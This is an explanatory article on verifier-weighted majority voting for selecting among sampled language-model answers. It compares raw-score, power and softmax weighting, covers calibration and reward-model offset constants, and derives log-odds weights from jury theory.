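# Verifier-Weighted Majority Voting and Why Score Magnitudes Matter

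## How is one answer chosen from many scored samples?

Verifier-weighted majority voting selects one final answer from a language model's several attempts at the same problem. A second model, the verifier, scores each attempt. The method then adds up the scores of attempts that reach the same answer and selects the answer with the highest total. It is a form of test-time scaling, which uses extra computation to answer a question instead of to train a larger model. It best suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions because it is easy to check whether two attempts agree.

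At each step, a language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A second run on the same question may therefore follow different reasoning and reach a different answer. More attempts raise the chance that at least one is right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answer each problem eight times. On OlympiadBench, a hard mathematics benchmark, at least one of the eight answers was correct for 59.6 percent of the problems, but the most common answer, which majority voting selects, was correct for only 44.4 percent. For about 15 percent of the problems, then, the model found the right answer but voting selected a wrong one. A better selection rule could recover some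 of these answers, but it has to do so without knowing which are correct.

### Where the scores come from

The standard recipe for training a verifier comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the solution is correct. Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this recipe marks them as right. That matters little for a vote over final answers, because the vote decides only the answer.

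We can also ask the language model itself whether an answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes" as the score. This takes little compute, and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this method. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a verifier on comparisons between solutions. The training loss falls as correct solutions score further above incorrect ones, and a mild penalty keeps the scores near zero. The comparison uses only the differences between scores, so the training doesn't tie a particular score to a particular chance of being right. Below, "verifier" means any model that gives a sampled solution a score meant to reflect whether it is correct.

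A process reward model, or PRM, is a verifier that scores each reasoning step, while an outcome reward model judges only the outcome. Training a PRM requires step labels, which are expensive. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from it onward counted as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that supervising steps was significantly more effective than supervising outcomes at every amount of data tested. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, then produced step labels without human annotators. From a given step, a model finishes the solution eight times, and the step counts as good if any of the eight reaches the known answer. A softer label is the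 fraction of the eight that reach it.

A weighted vote uses one number per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. If a solution has four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, its last score is 0.9, its minimum is 0.6 and its product is 0.44. The choice of rule can therefore roughly double the solution's weight in the vote. The product also shrinks with length. Five steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.77 and ten to 0.60, though no single step is worse. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses the geometric mean, which removes this length effect and gives 0.81 for the four-step solution.

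Which convention makes sense depends on what the step scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying the scores or taking the lowest is reasonable if each one is the probability that its step is correct. But a PRM trained on sampled completions, like the one in *Math-Shepherd*, predicts at each step whether the solution will reach the correct answer. Multiplying these predictions counts the same evidence repeatedly because they overlap, and the last one already accounts for all the earlier steps. The group's best-of-8 tests supported this. The last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on completions, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgements by humans or another language model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) also found that the last score worked best for its own PRM, which was trained on soft labels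 from completions.

Papers do not consistently follow this advice. *Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum, although its labels come from completions, and *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) records the minimum, product, mean and last step for a single PRM, with the product as default. The choice matters less for some PRMs. In four that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions, so the minimum and last-step scores were identical for those solutions.

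### Three rules

Suppose there are N samples for one question. Sample i ends in the answer $a_i$ and has the score $s_i$. Samples that end in the same answer $a$ form an answer group, with $n_a$ members and mean score $\bar s_a$. "Arg max" means the answer or sample that maximizes the quantity after it.

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, takes the answer with the largest group:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \; n_a$$

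Best-of-N takes the answer of the one sample with the highest score:

$$\hat a = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \; s_i$$

Raw-score voting takes the answer whose group has the largest sum of scores, which is the same as group size times mean score:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i \;=\; \arg\max_a \; n_a\,\bar s_a$$

Weighted voting is any rule that gives each sample a weight and sums the weights within each answer group. The weight may be some function of the sample's score. In the simplest case, raw-score voting, it is the score itself.

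Five samples are enough for the rules to give different answers. For example, three might end in answer A, each with a score of 0.5, and two in answer B, each with a score of 0.8.

| Answer | Samples | Highest score | Mean score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Majority voting picks A by three votes to two. Best-of-N picks B. Raw-score voting also picks B, but only by 1.6 to 1.5.

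B wins that last vote because its mean score is 1.6 times A's, while A has only 1.5 times as many samples. In any two-answer vote using raw scores, the answer with fewer samples wins if its advantage in mean score is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in size. Since these scores cannot exceed 1, B's two samples can total at most 2, so B could not win if A's three samples averaged more than two thirds. Raising each of A's scores to 0.55 would make A win by 1.65 to 1.6 without changing how the samples rank.

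Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring sample, regardless of how many samples agree. If forty samples give answer A with a score of 0.79 each and one gives B with a score of 0.80, best-of-N returns B. Raw-score voting adds up the scores for each answer, so it returns A by 31.6 to 0.8. Majority voting also returns A, but it ignores scores and would return A even if all forty samples scored 0.01.

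The product form of the third rule separates the evidence in the agreement from the evidence in the scores. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) uses nearly the same form, multiplying an answer's frequency by a smoothed mean score. It smooths the mean because its verifier gives only zeros and ones, so an answer's total could otherwise be zero. Dropping the frequency and comparing groups by their mean weight ignores group size, so a group of one can beat a group of thirty. This did badly in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which weighted each sample by the length-adjusted probability the model had assigned to its text. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, summing those weights gave 74.1 percent accuracy, while averaging them gave 22.1 percent.

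### Answers that can be grouped

Both voting rules require a program that can tell when two samples give the same answer. On GSM8K, exact string matching is enough because every answer is an integer. In other areas of mathematics, the same answer can be written in different ways. If the answers in the two B samples had been written as "1/2" and "0.5", exact matching would treat them as separate answers with 0.8 each, and A would win with 1.5. Montgomery and colleagues compare answers with a reference solution using a tool that checks whether expressions are symbolically equivalent, and grouping samples needs much the same check.

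Free-form text and computer code have no such final answer to compare. Two programs can do the same thing with hardly a line in common, and two good summaries of an article will almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to problems with a fixed set of answers, though they add that it could in principle extend to open text if there were a good measure of whether two outputs agree. Uesato and colleagues note the same limitation for the score-weighted vote. Best-of-N does not have this limitation because it never compares one sample's answer with another's.

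### How the rules arose

The three rules appeared within about a year. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K together with their trained verifier, which ranked 100 solutions per problem and returned the top one. They also tried giving one vote to each of the highest-ranked solutions, which is a crude weighted vote with weights of one and zero. This worked best when only the top three to five of 100 samples voted, or about the top 30 of 3,200. In March 2022, Wang and colleagues at Google used no verifier and chose the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

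In June 2022, Li, Lin and colleagues combined majority voting with verifier scores in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. Counting votes fails when most samples contain faulty reasoning and only a minority are sound, so they weighted each vote by the verifier's estimated probability that the sample was correct, added up the weights for each answer, and called the method a "voting verifier". They presented the sum as a way to use both signals, without deriving it. That November, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same formula to 96 samples per problem under the name "RM-weighted decoding" (RM for reward model), and reported that it did slightly better than taking the top-scoring sample. They returned the highest-scoring solution that reached the chosen answer, so the user also received a worked argument. A year later, *Math-Shepherd* used the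 rule with a PRM trained without human labels, weighting each of 256 solutions by its lowest step score. All of these are raw-score voting, which Montgomery and colleagues call "weighted self-consistency".

### Calibration, ranking quality and log-odds

A verifier is calibrated when its scores match how often samples are correct, so that 80 percent of the samples it scores 0.8 are correct. If only 60 out of 100 such samples are correct, the verifier is overconfident at that score. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups samples into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct samples, weighting each bin by its number of samples. Suppose the data consists of those 100 samples and 100 others that all score 0.5, half of which are correct. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

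Ranking quality is how often a correct sample scores higher than an incorrect one, regardless of the size of the gap. If two correct samples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, then three of the four correct-incorrect pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is not), so the ranking quality is 0.75. This figure is usually called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and random scoring would give about 0.5. Voting compares only samples for the same question. Ranking quality measured within questions, rather than across a pool of questions, is called within-question discrimination, or WQD.

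Calibration and ranking quality are easy to confuse. A verifier that scores every sample 0.6, when 60 percent of the samples are correct, is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them. One that scores every correct sample 0.51 and every incorrect one 0.50 ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. Wang and colleagues may have run into something like the second case. Their length-adjusted probabilities were so close together that the weighted vote scored almost the same as a plain count on GSM8K, 74.1 against 74.4 percent. They inferred in a footnote that the model was poorly calibrated and therefore could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. But nearly equal weights can still rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and adding the weights up would barely show that ranking.

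Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues trained models to report better-calibrated confidence. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, calibration on the MathQA benchmark improved, with ECE falling from 13.2 to 4.3 percent, but ranking got worse, with AUC falling from 78.9 to 66.1 percent. The training changed the solutions as well as the scores, so the figures from before and after training describe different samples.

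The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. At 0.5 the log-odds are zero, and at 0.2 they are −1.39. The scale stretches towards the ends, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. Replacing every score with its log-odds keeps the ranking the same, so best-of-N returns the same sample, but it can change the result of a vote. Scores below 0.5 become negative weights, whereas under raw-score voting even a sample scored just above 0 adds a little to its answer's total. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the best weights for PRM-scored votes are strongly negative for low-quality solutions, so that such a sample counts against its own answer.

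## Why can two verifiers with the same ranking elect different answers?

In the same five samples, three give answer A with scores of 0.5 and two give answer B with scores of 0.8. If a second verifier gives each sample the square root of its first score, A's samples score 0.71 and B's score 0.89. The order of the samples hasn't changed, so ranking quality is the same and best-of-N still returns B. But raw-score voting switches from B, which won by 1.6 to 1.5 under the first verifier, to A, which wins by 2.12 to 1.79 under the second.

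The winner changes because taking square roots shrinks the ratio between the scores. B's samples now score only 1.26 times as much as A's, instead of 1.6 times, which is not enough to make up for A having 1.5 times as many samples.

A line of algebra gives the general rule. B beats A when $n_B\,\bar s_B > n_A\,\bar s_A$. If the scores are positive, dividing both sides by $n_B\,\bar s_A$ gives

$$\frac{\bar s_B}{\bar s_A} > \frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

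With more than two answers, the winner has to pass this test, the ratio rule, against every rival. A ranking gives only part of the information needed to apply the rule. It shows that B's samples score higher than A's, but not whether they score 1 percent higher or ten times higher.

Even a perfect ranking of the samples doesn't determine which answer wins. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a question with two possible answers and a model that gives the correct one 60 percent of the time. Majority voting needs 40 samples to be right 90 percent of the time. If each correct sample has twice the weight of an incorrect one, fewer than 10 samples are enough, because the correct answer then wins whenever it has more than a third of the samples.

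By the ratio rule, this saving depends on the factor of two. If correct samples weigh $\rho$ times as much as incorrect ones, the correct answer needs a share above $1/(1+\rho)$. A verifier with a factor of 1.01 also ranks the samples perfectly, but the correct answer needs 49.75 percent of them, barely less than the half that majority voting requires.

### How large a lead can the scores overturn?

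Suppose all the scores for a question are positive and lie between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$. One group's mean score can be at most $M/m$ times another's, so by the ratio rule the scores can overturn only vote ratios smaller than $M/m$. For scores between 0.7 and 1, this limit is about 1.43, so they can never reverse a 3-to-2 vote, which has a ratio of 1.5, however well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

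Drawing more samples does not loosen the limit. If 100 samples split between two answers and score between 0.7 and 1, a 59 to 41 majority always wins. A 58 to 42 majority can lose, but only if nearly all of the smaller group score close to 1 and nearly all of the larger group close to 0.7. The limit depends on the range of scores within a single question. A verifier may use the whole scale from 0 to 1 across a benchmark and still give similar scores to all the samples for any one question.

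Wang and colleagues' weighted vote produced a weak result, and a later attempt to use a model's own checks of its reasoning failed. Researchers blamed both on scores that were too similar, according to Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found that a vote can use the information in such scores once the gaps between them are wider.

Scores can also be too far apart. If the lowest score is close to zero, $M/m$ has no useful upper bound and one sample may decide the vote. With $N$ samples, this always happens if the top score is more than $N - 1$ times the next highest, because the other scores add up to less than the top score.

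Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) report a failure of this kind in *Score × Decoder*. They drew 100 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. One vote weight they tried was the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, raised to the fourth power. With that exponent, a solution only 3.2 times as probable as the next one outweighs the other 99 combined, and the probabilities of long texts easily differ by more than that. This vote's accuracy collapsed on the version of the model without instruction tuning. Cheng and colleagues conclude that single high-scoring samples dominated the vote and pushed it towards best-of-N.

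They give the same explanation for why a length-adjusted probability is unstable, but it is less convincing there. They note in their own appendix that adjusting for length narrows the range.

### Two families of vote weights

If the spread of the scores decides how much they count, it makes sense to control the spread directly. One way is to raise each score to a power $g$ before adding:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i^{\,g}$$

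This works for positive scores. At $g = 0$ every weight is 1, which gives majority voting, and $g = 1$ gives raw-score voting. As $g$ grows, the highest-scoring sample outweighs all the others and the result approaches best-of-N. (If several samples tie for the top score, the answer with the most of them wins.) The five samples show the change:

| Power $g$ | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
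| 0 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.79 | A |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.28 | B |

Raising the scores to the power $g$ raises their ratio to the same power, so B's advantage becomes $1.6^g$. This exceeds A's lead of 1.5 once $g$ is above 0.86. The range limit changes in the same way, from $M/m$ to $(M/m)^g$. Squaring scores between 0.7 and 1 raises the limit from 1.43 to 2.04, which is enough to reverse a 3-to-2 vote. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) considers the same family of weights for voting between people, where the power applied to a participant's assessment score controls how selective the vote is.

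Raw-score voting can elect an answer that neither majority voting nor best-of-N would pick. Suppose four samples give answer A with scores of 0.4, three give B with 0.7, and one gives C with 0.9. Majority voting picks A and best-of-N picks C. Raw-score voting picks B, whose scores total 2.1, against 1.6 for A and 0.9 for C. If the scores are raised to a power before they are summed, B still wins for any power from about 0.51 to 4.4.

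The other family uses the exponential function. Taubenfeld and colleagues weight each sample by a softmax of its score, with a setting $T$ called the temperature:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, and because it is the same for every sample of a question, it doesn't affect which answer wins. A very high temperature makes the weights almost equal and gives majority voting. A temperature close to zero puts almost all the weight on the highest score and gives best-of-N.

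Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. In the five-sample example, the difference of 0.3 makes each B sample weigh $e^{0.3/T}$ times as much as each A sample, so B wins if $T$ is below 0.74. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 would give the same relative weights because they also differ by 0.3. Under raw-score voting, those scores would make each B sample weigh four times as much as each A sample, up from 1.6 times.

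The right temperature depends on the units of the score. For scores between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 lets one sample weigh at most 2.72 times as much as another. For scores out of 100, the same temperature gives a sample 148 times the weight of one that scores five points lower, so the vote is close to best-of-N. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore searched temperatures from 0.0001 to 10,000 for each model and type of score, and found that weighting by scores out of 100 at an untuned temperature of 1 could do worse than an unweighted vote.

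No temperature reproduces raw-score voting exactly. When $T$ is large compared with the scores, $e^{s/T}$ is close to $1 + s/T$, which is proportional to $T + s$. A high-temperature softmax vote is therefore nearly a raw-score vote with $T$ added to every score.

### Which changes leave the winner the same?

The table shows, for each rule, whether applying the same change to every score for a question can change the winner. The samples, their answers, $g$ and $T$ stay fixed. For the power family, $g$ is above zero and all scores stay positive.

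| Rule | Any order-preserving change | Multiplying by a positive constant | Adding a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| Best-of-N | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| Rank-based voting | Same winner | Same winner | Same winner |
| Raw-score voting | Can change | Same winner | Can change |
| Power weights | Can change | Same winner | Can change |
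| Softmax weights | Can change | Can change | Same winner |

Like best-of-N, a rank-based vote uses only the order of the scores. For five samples, it might give the highest-scoring one a weight of 5, the next a weight of 4, and so on down to 1. The software library scorio, which is used to choose among sampled answers, includes this rule as Borda voting. In the five-sample example, B wins by 9 to 6, with or without the square roots. Rank-based voting is therefore one possible remedy for unreliable score sizes, but it also discards any useful information in them.

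Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies every answer's total by 100, so the winner under raw-score voting is the same whether scores are out of 1 or out of 100. In a softmax vote, the same rescaling has the effect of dividing the temperature $T$ by 100, so multiplying $T$ by 100 restores the original weights.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every softmax weight by $e^{c/T}$, which cancels when the weights are normalized. scorio relies on this when it subtracts the highest score from every score before computing the exponentials, to avoid overflow. In a vote weighted by raw scores, adding a constant can change the winner.

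### What happens when every score gains the same amount?

Suppose answer A has three samples that each score 1, and answer B has two that each score 2. Raw-score voting picks B by 4 to 3. Adding 2 to every score makes A win by 9 to 8. The differences between the scores haven't changed, but A's total rises by 6 and B's by only 4 because A has more samples.

In general, adding $c$ to every score changes an answer's total to

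$$\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} (s_i + c) \;=\; \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i \;+\; c\,n_a$$

Each answer's new total is its old total plus $c$ times its number of samples. If $c$ is positive and large, the counts outweigh the scores and the result is the same as majority voting. In this example, A wins once $c$ exceeds 1. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.5 and 0.8, any $c$ above 0.1 is enough.

A large negative constant favours answers with few samples, because each extra sample lowers its answer's total. If a sixth sample gives answer C and scores 0, subtracting 10 from every score leaves A with −27, B with −16 and C with −10. C wins even though its only sample has the lowest score of the six. The same six samples can elect A, B or C, depending only on the constant.

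Negative scores can cause this by accident. A common confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which is never above zero. If three samples give one answer with a score of −0.2 each and a single sample gives another with −0.5, the second answer wins with a total of −0.5 against −0.6, although it has less support and a lower score per sample. The scorio documentation warns against using these negative values directly as vote weights and suggests exponentiating them first, which makes them positive.

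### Reward models without a fixed zero

For many reward models, the training method leaves this constant undetermined. These models learn from pairs of responses in which a judge preferred one to the other. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward $r$ and the probability that the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

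Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the judges' choices. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the preferred response a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 4 and 3. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook).

The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and describes this ambiguity as well known. Two reward models can therefore fit the training data equally well, rank every set of samples identically and still elect different answers in a raw-score vote. Subtracting one fixed number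 from every score in a benchmark would not fix this if the constant varies between prompts.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that taking the median or minimum reward across models is meaningless if each model's rewards are shifted by a different constant. It therefore adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses several prediction heads on one reward model and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It adds a similar penalty because the heads' rewards could otherwise drift apart by arbitrary amounts, making the heads appear to disagree.

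A raw-score vote has this problem even with a single reward model, because each answer's total includes the constant once for every sample that gave that answer. A penalty like the one in *Helping or Herding?* fixes the constant, but it doesn't make a reward of zero mean an even chance of being right. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), uses that require calibrated confidence need an extra step to convert the reward into a probability.

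The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each reward into a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but the winner still depends on the constant added to every reward. With rewards of 1 for each of A's three samples and 2 for each of B's two, the totals after the sigmoid are 2.19 and 1.76, so A wins. If training had happened to produce rewards 5 lower, the totals would be 0.05 and 0.09, and B would win.

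Softmax weights avoid the problem because the constant cancels. In its original form, the Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. The reward is the logarithm of that strength, so a softmax vote at temperature 1 adds up the strengths of the samples behind each answer. In the example, B wins by 14.8 to 8.2, and changing the constant would multiply both totals by the same factor. Doubling the rewards, however, changes the predicted preferences. A reward gap of 1 means the higher-scoring sample has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, while a gap of 2 means 88 percent.

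Rewards come closer to measuring correctness when each training pair has one correct and one incorrect solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this still produces a Bradley–Terry model, so the constant remains free, but the differences now have a clear meaning. Suppose two solutions have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being correct, and whether one is correct is independent of the other. If exactly one of them is correct, the odds that it is solution 1 are

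$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is the log-odds of $p_1$ minus the log-odds of $p_2$. Under these assumptions, an ideally trained reward equals the log-odds that the solution is correct, plus an unknown constant for the prompt. For solutions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Rewards of 12.20 and 10.41 would fit the training pairs just as well, but summing them would give something close to majority voting. The weight that theory recommends is also based on log-odds, so anyone voting with these rewards has to find the constant some other way.

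## What weight should a vote carry in theory?

The log-odds weight comes from research on committees and juries. Suppose people vote on a question with two options, and voter $i$ picks the right one with a known probability $p_i$. Each option is equally likely to be right beforehand, and the voters make mistakes independently. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that option A is right once the votes are in:

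$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes } A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\Big/ \prod_{i \text{ votes } B} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A is more likely to be right when the log-odds of its voters add up to more than the log-odds of B's voters, so the best weight for a vote is

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit them with finding this rule independently and add that it had already appeared in pattern recognition and automata theory.

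Shapley and Grofman give an example with five voters. Two are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. Following one of the strong voters gives the right decision 90.0 percent of the time, a simple majority 87.7 percent, and a log-odds vote 92.7 percent. The weights are 2.20 for a strong voter and 0.41 for a weak one. If the strong voters agree, they win. If they disagree, they cancel out and the other three decide. (The paper prints the weights as 0.95 and 0.18, which are base-10 logarithms, but changing the base only rescales every weight.)

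Other weights would work equally well for these five people, because the result depends only on which coalitions can win. But log-odds weights are the only ones, up to scale, that are best in every group, and a voter's weight doesn't depend on who else is voting. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which reverses their vote. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that this makes a judge who is right 30 percent of the time as useful as one who is right 70 percent of the time.

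With more than two options, being right less than half the time can still be useful. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weight for $m$ options:

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i\,(m-1)}{1-p_i}$$

This weight is zero at $p_i = 1/m$, the accuracy of random guessing. On a four-option question, a voter who is right 40 percent of the time has a weight of 0.69. The voter is usually wrong, but the mistakes are split among three options, so the voter picks each wrong option only 20 percent of the time on average.

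### From voters to scored samples

If every voter is equally accurate, every vote should carry the same weight. Ai and colleagues conclude that majority voting is optimal for repeated samples from one model. A verifier changes this because its scores distinguish one sample from another. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, by Kuang, Wang and colleagues, works out how much a scored sample should count.

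Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers this question correctly, and let $m$ be the number of possible answers. Let $f_1(s)$ be the probability, or probability density, of a score $s$ for a correct sample, and $f_0(s)$ the same for an incorrect sample. The derivation makes these assumptions:

- Before sampling, all $m$ answers are equally likely to be right.
- Once the right answer is fixed, the samples are independent, and each score depends only on its own sample.
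- The model spreads its mistakes evenly, so each wrong answer has probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$.
- A sample's score depends only on whether the sample is correct. The paper doesn't list this, but the derivation needs it, because the last step drops the particular solution from the probability of its score.

Now suppose that answer $a$ is right. Every sample in its group is then correct and every other sample is incorrect, so the probability of all the observed answers and scores is

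$$P(\text{data} \mid a) = \prod_{i:\,a_i=a} q\,f_1(s_i) \;\prod_{i:\,a_i\neq a} \frac{1-q}{m-1}\,f_0(s_i)$$

We want the answer that makes this largest. Dividing by $\frac{1-q}{m-1}f_0(s_i)$ for every sample, inside and outside the group, doesn't change which answer wins, because that product is the same for all answers. The samples outside the group then cancel:

$$\prod_{i:\,a_i=a} \frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)} \cdot \frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

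The logarithm of this product is a sum over the samples in the group, which makes it a weighted vote with weights

$$w_i = \log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term is the log-likelihood ratio of the score. It is zero if correct and incorrect samples get that score equally often. The second term is the same for every sample and is the weight a vote would have without its score. It is positive if the model does better than random guessing on this question.

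For example, suppose $q$ is 0.4 and $m$ is 4, so the second term is 0.69. If correct samples get a certain score three times as often as incorrect ones, a sample with that score has a weight of 1.79. If correct samples get it only a third as often, the weight is −0.41.

Such negative weights follow the verifier's judgement, because a low score means that the solution is probably wrong and the sample should count against its answer. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, instead treats them as votes against the verifier and asks why an optimal rule would include them.

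### What is a calibrated score worth?

A verifier usually gives a score and not a likelihood ratio. Suppose the score is calibrated on this very question, across all the samples the model might produce for it. Bayes' rule then relates the score to the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio is therefore $\text{logit}(s) - \text{logit}(q)$. Substituting this into the theorem cancels $q$:

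$$w = \text{logit}(s) + \log(m-1)$$

A score calibrated on the question already reflects the model's accuracy, so weighting the vote doesn't require a separate estimate of $q$. The weight is the same as for a voter choosing among $m$ options, with the score in place of the voter's accuracy. It is zero at $s = 1/m$ and negative below that. A sample scored 0.2 has a weight of −1.39 when there are two possible answers, −0.29 when there are four and 0.81 when there are ten.

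An answer that no sample gave has a total of zero. If every sample for a four-option question answers A with a score of 0.1, A's total is negative, so in theory the best choice is one of the three options that never appeared. The usual voting rules choose only among sampled answers, so they would pick A.

Calibration on one question is a demanding condition. Developers usually check calibration on a pool of questions, which may be easier or harder than the one at hand. Let $r$ be the pool's base rate, meaning the share of all its samples that are correct. The scores then satisfy Bayes' rule with $r$ in place of $q$, so the log-likelihood ratio is $\text{logit}(s) - \text{logit}(r)$. If correct and incorrect samples get the same range of scores on this question as in the pool, the weight becomes

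$$w = \text{logit}(s) + \log(m-1) + \text{logit}(q) - \text{logit}(r)$$

The last two terms correct for the base rate, and they can be large. Suppose 60 percent of the samples in the pool are correct, but the model is right only 20 percent of the time on a particular four-option question. The correction is −1.79, which moves the zero point from 0.25 to 0.67, so a sample scored 0.6 now counts against its answer. A score of 0.6 equals the base rate and adds no evidence, so the sample has the same 20 percent chance of being right as any other sample on this question, which is below the 25 percent chance from random guessing.

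The correction adds the same constant to every vote on a question, so it favours larger groups on questions that are easier than the pool average and smaller groups on harder ones. It requires an estimate of $q$ for each new question, though some fitted versions of the weight instead use a single constant chosen on labelled examples.

### Three votes at 0.7 against two at 0.9

Even a perfectly calibrated probability is therefore not the right weight by itself. Suppose three samples give answer A with scores of 0.7 and two give answer B with scores of 0.9, and the scores are calibrated on this question. Raw-score voting picks A by 2.1 to 1.8. The log-odds are 0.85 for each A sample and 2.20 for each B sample, and each sample also gets $\log(m-1)$:

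| Possible answers $m$ | Added to each vote | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.54 | 4.39 | B |
| 4 | 1.10 | 5.84 | 6.59 | B |
| 10 | 2.20 | 9.13 | 8.79 | A |

B wins with up to seven possible answers, and A wins with eight or more. With two possible answers, wrong samples always agree, so agreement among three samples is weak evidence. With ten possible answers, wrong samples would rarely agree if mistakes were spread evenly, so A's third matching sample outweighs B's higher scores.

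Under the theorem's assumptions, B has an 86 percent chance of being right when $m$ is 2, and A has a 59 percent chance when $m$ is 10. Raw-score voting picks A for any value of $m$, so it picks the more likely answer when $m$ is 10 but not when $m$ is 2.

Much of the difference comes from the zero point. The log-odds curve is nearly straight around $1/m$, so the theoretical weight there is roughly proportional to $s - 1/m$. With two possible answers, subtracting 0.5 from each score makes B win by 0.8 to 0.6, and with ten, subtracting 0.1 makes A win by 1.8 to 1.6. These winners match those in the table, although the approximation is poor for a score of 0.9, which is far from both zero points.

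The theoretical vote becomes more like a plain count when the number of possible answers, $m$, is very large. If $m$ is 1,000, a sample scored 0.9 has a weight of 9.10 and a sample scored 0.1 has a weight of 4.71, so the first counts about twice as much as the second. In a raw-score vote, it would count nine times as much. This difference would matter for mathematics problems with open answers, if we knew what $m$ was for them. Kuang and colleagues define $m$ as the number of distinct candidate answers, which is clear for multiple choice, but an open problem has no fixed list of candidates.

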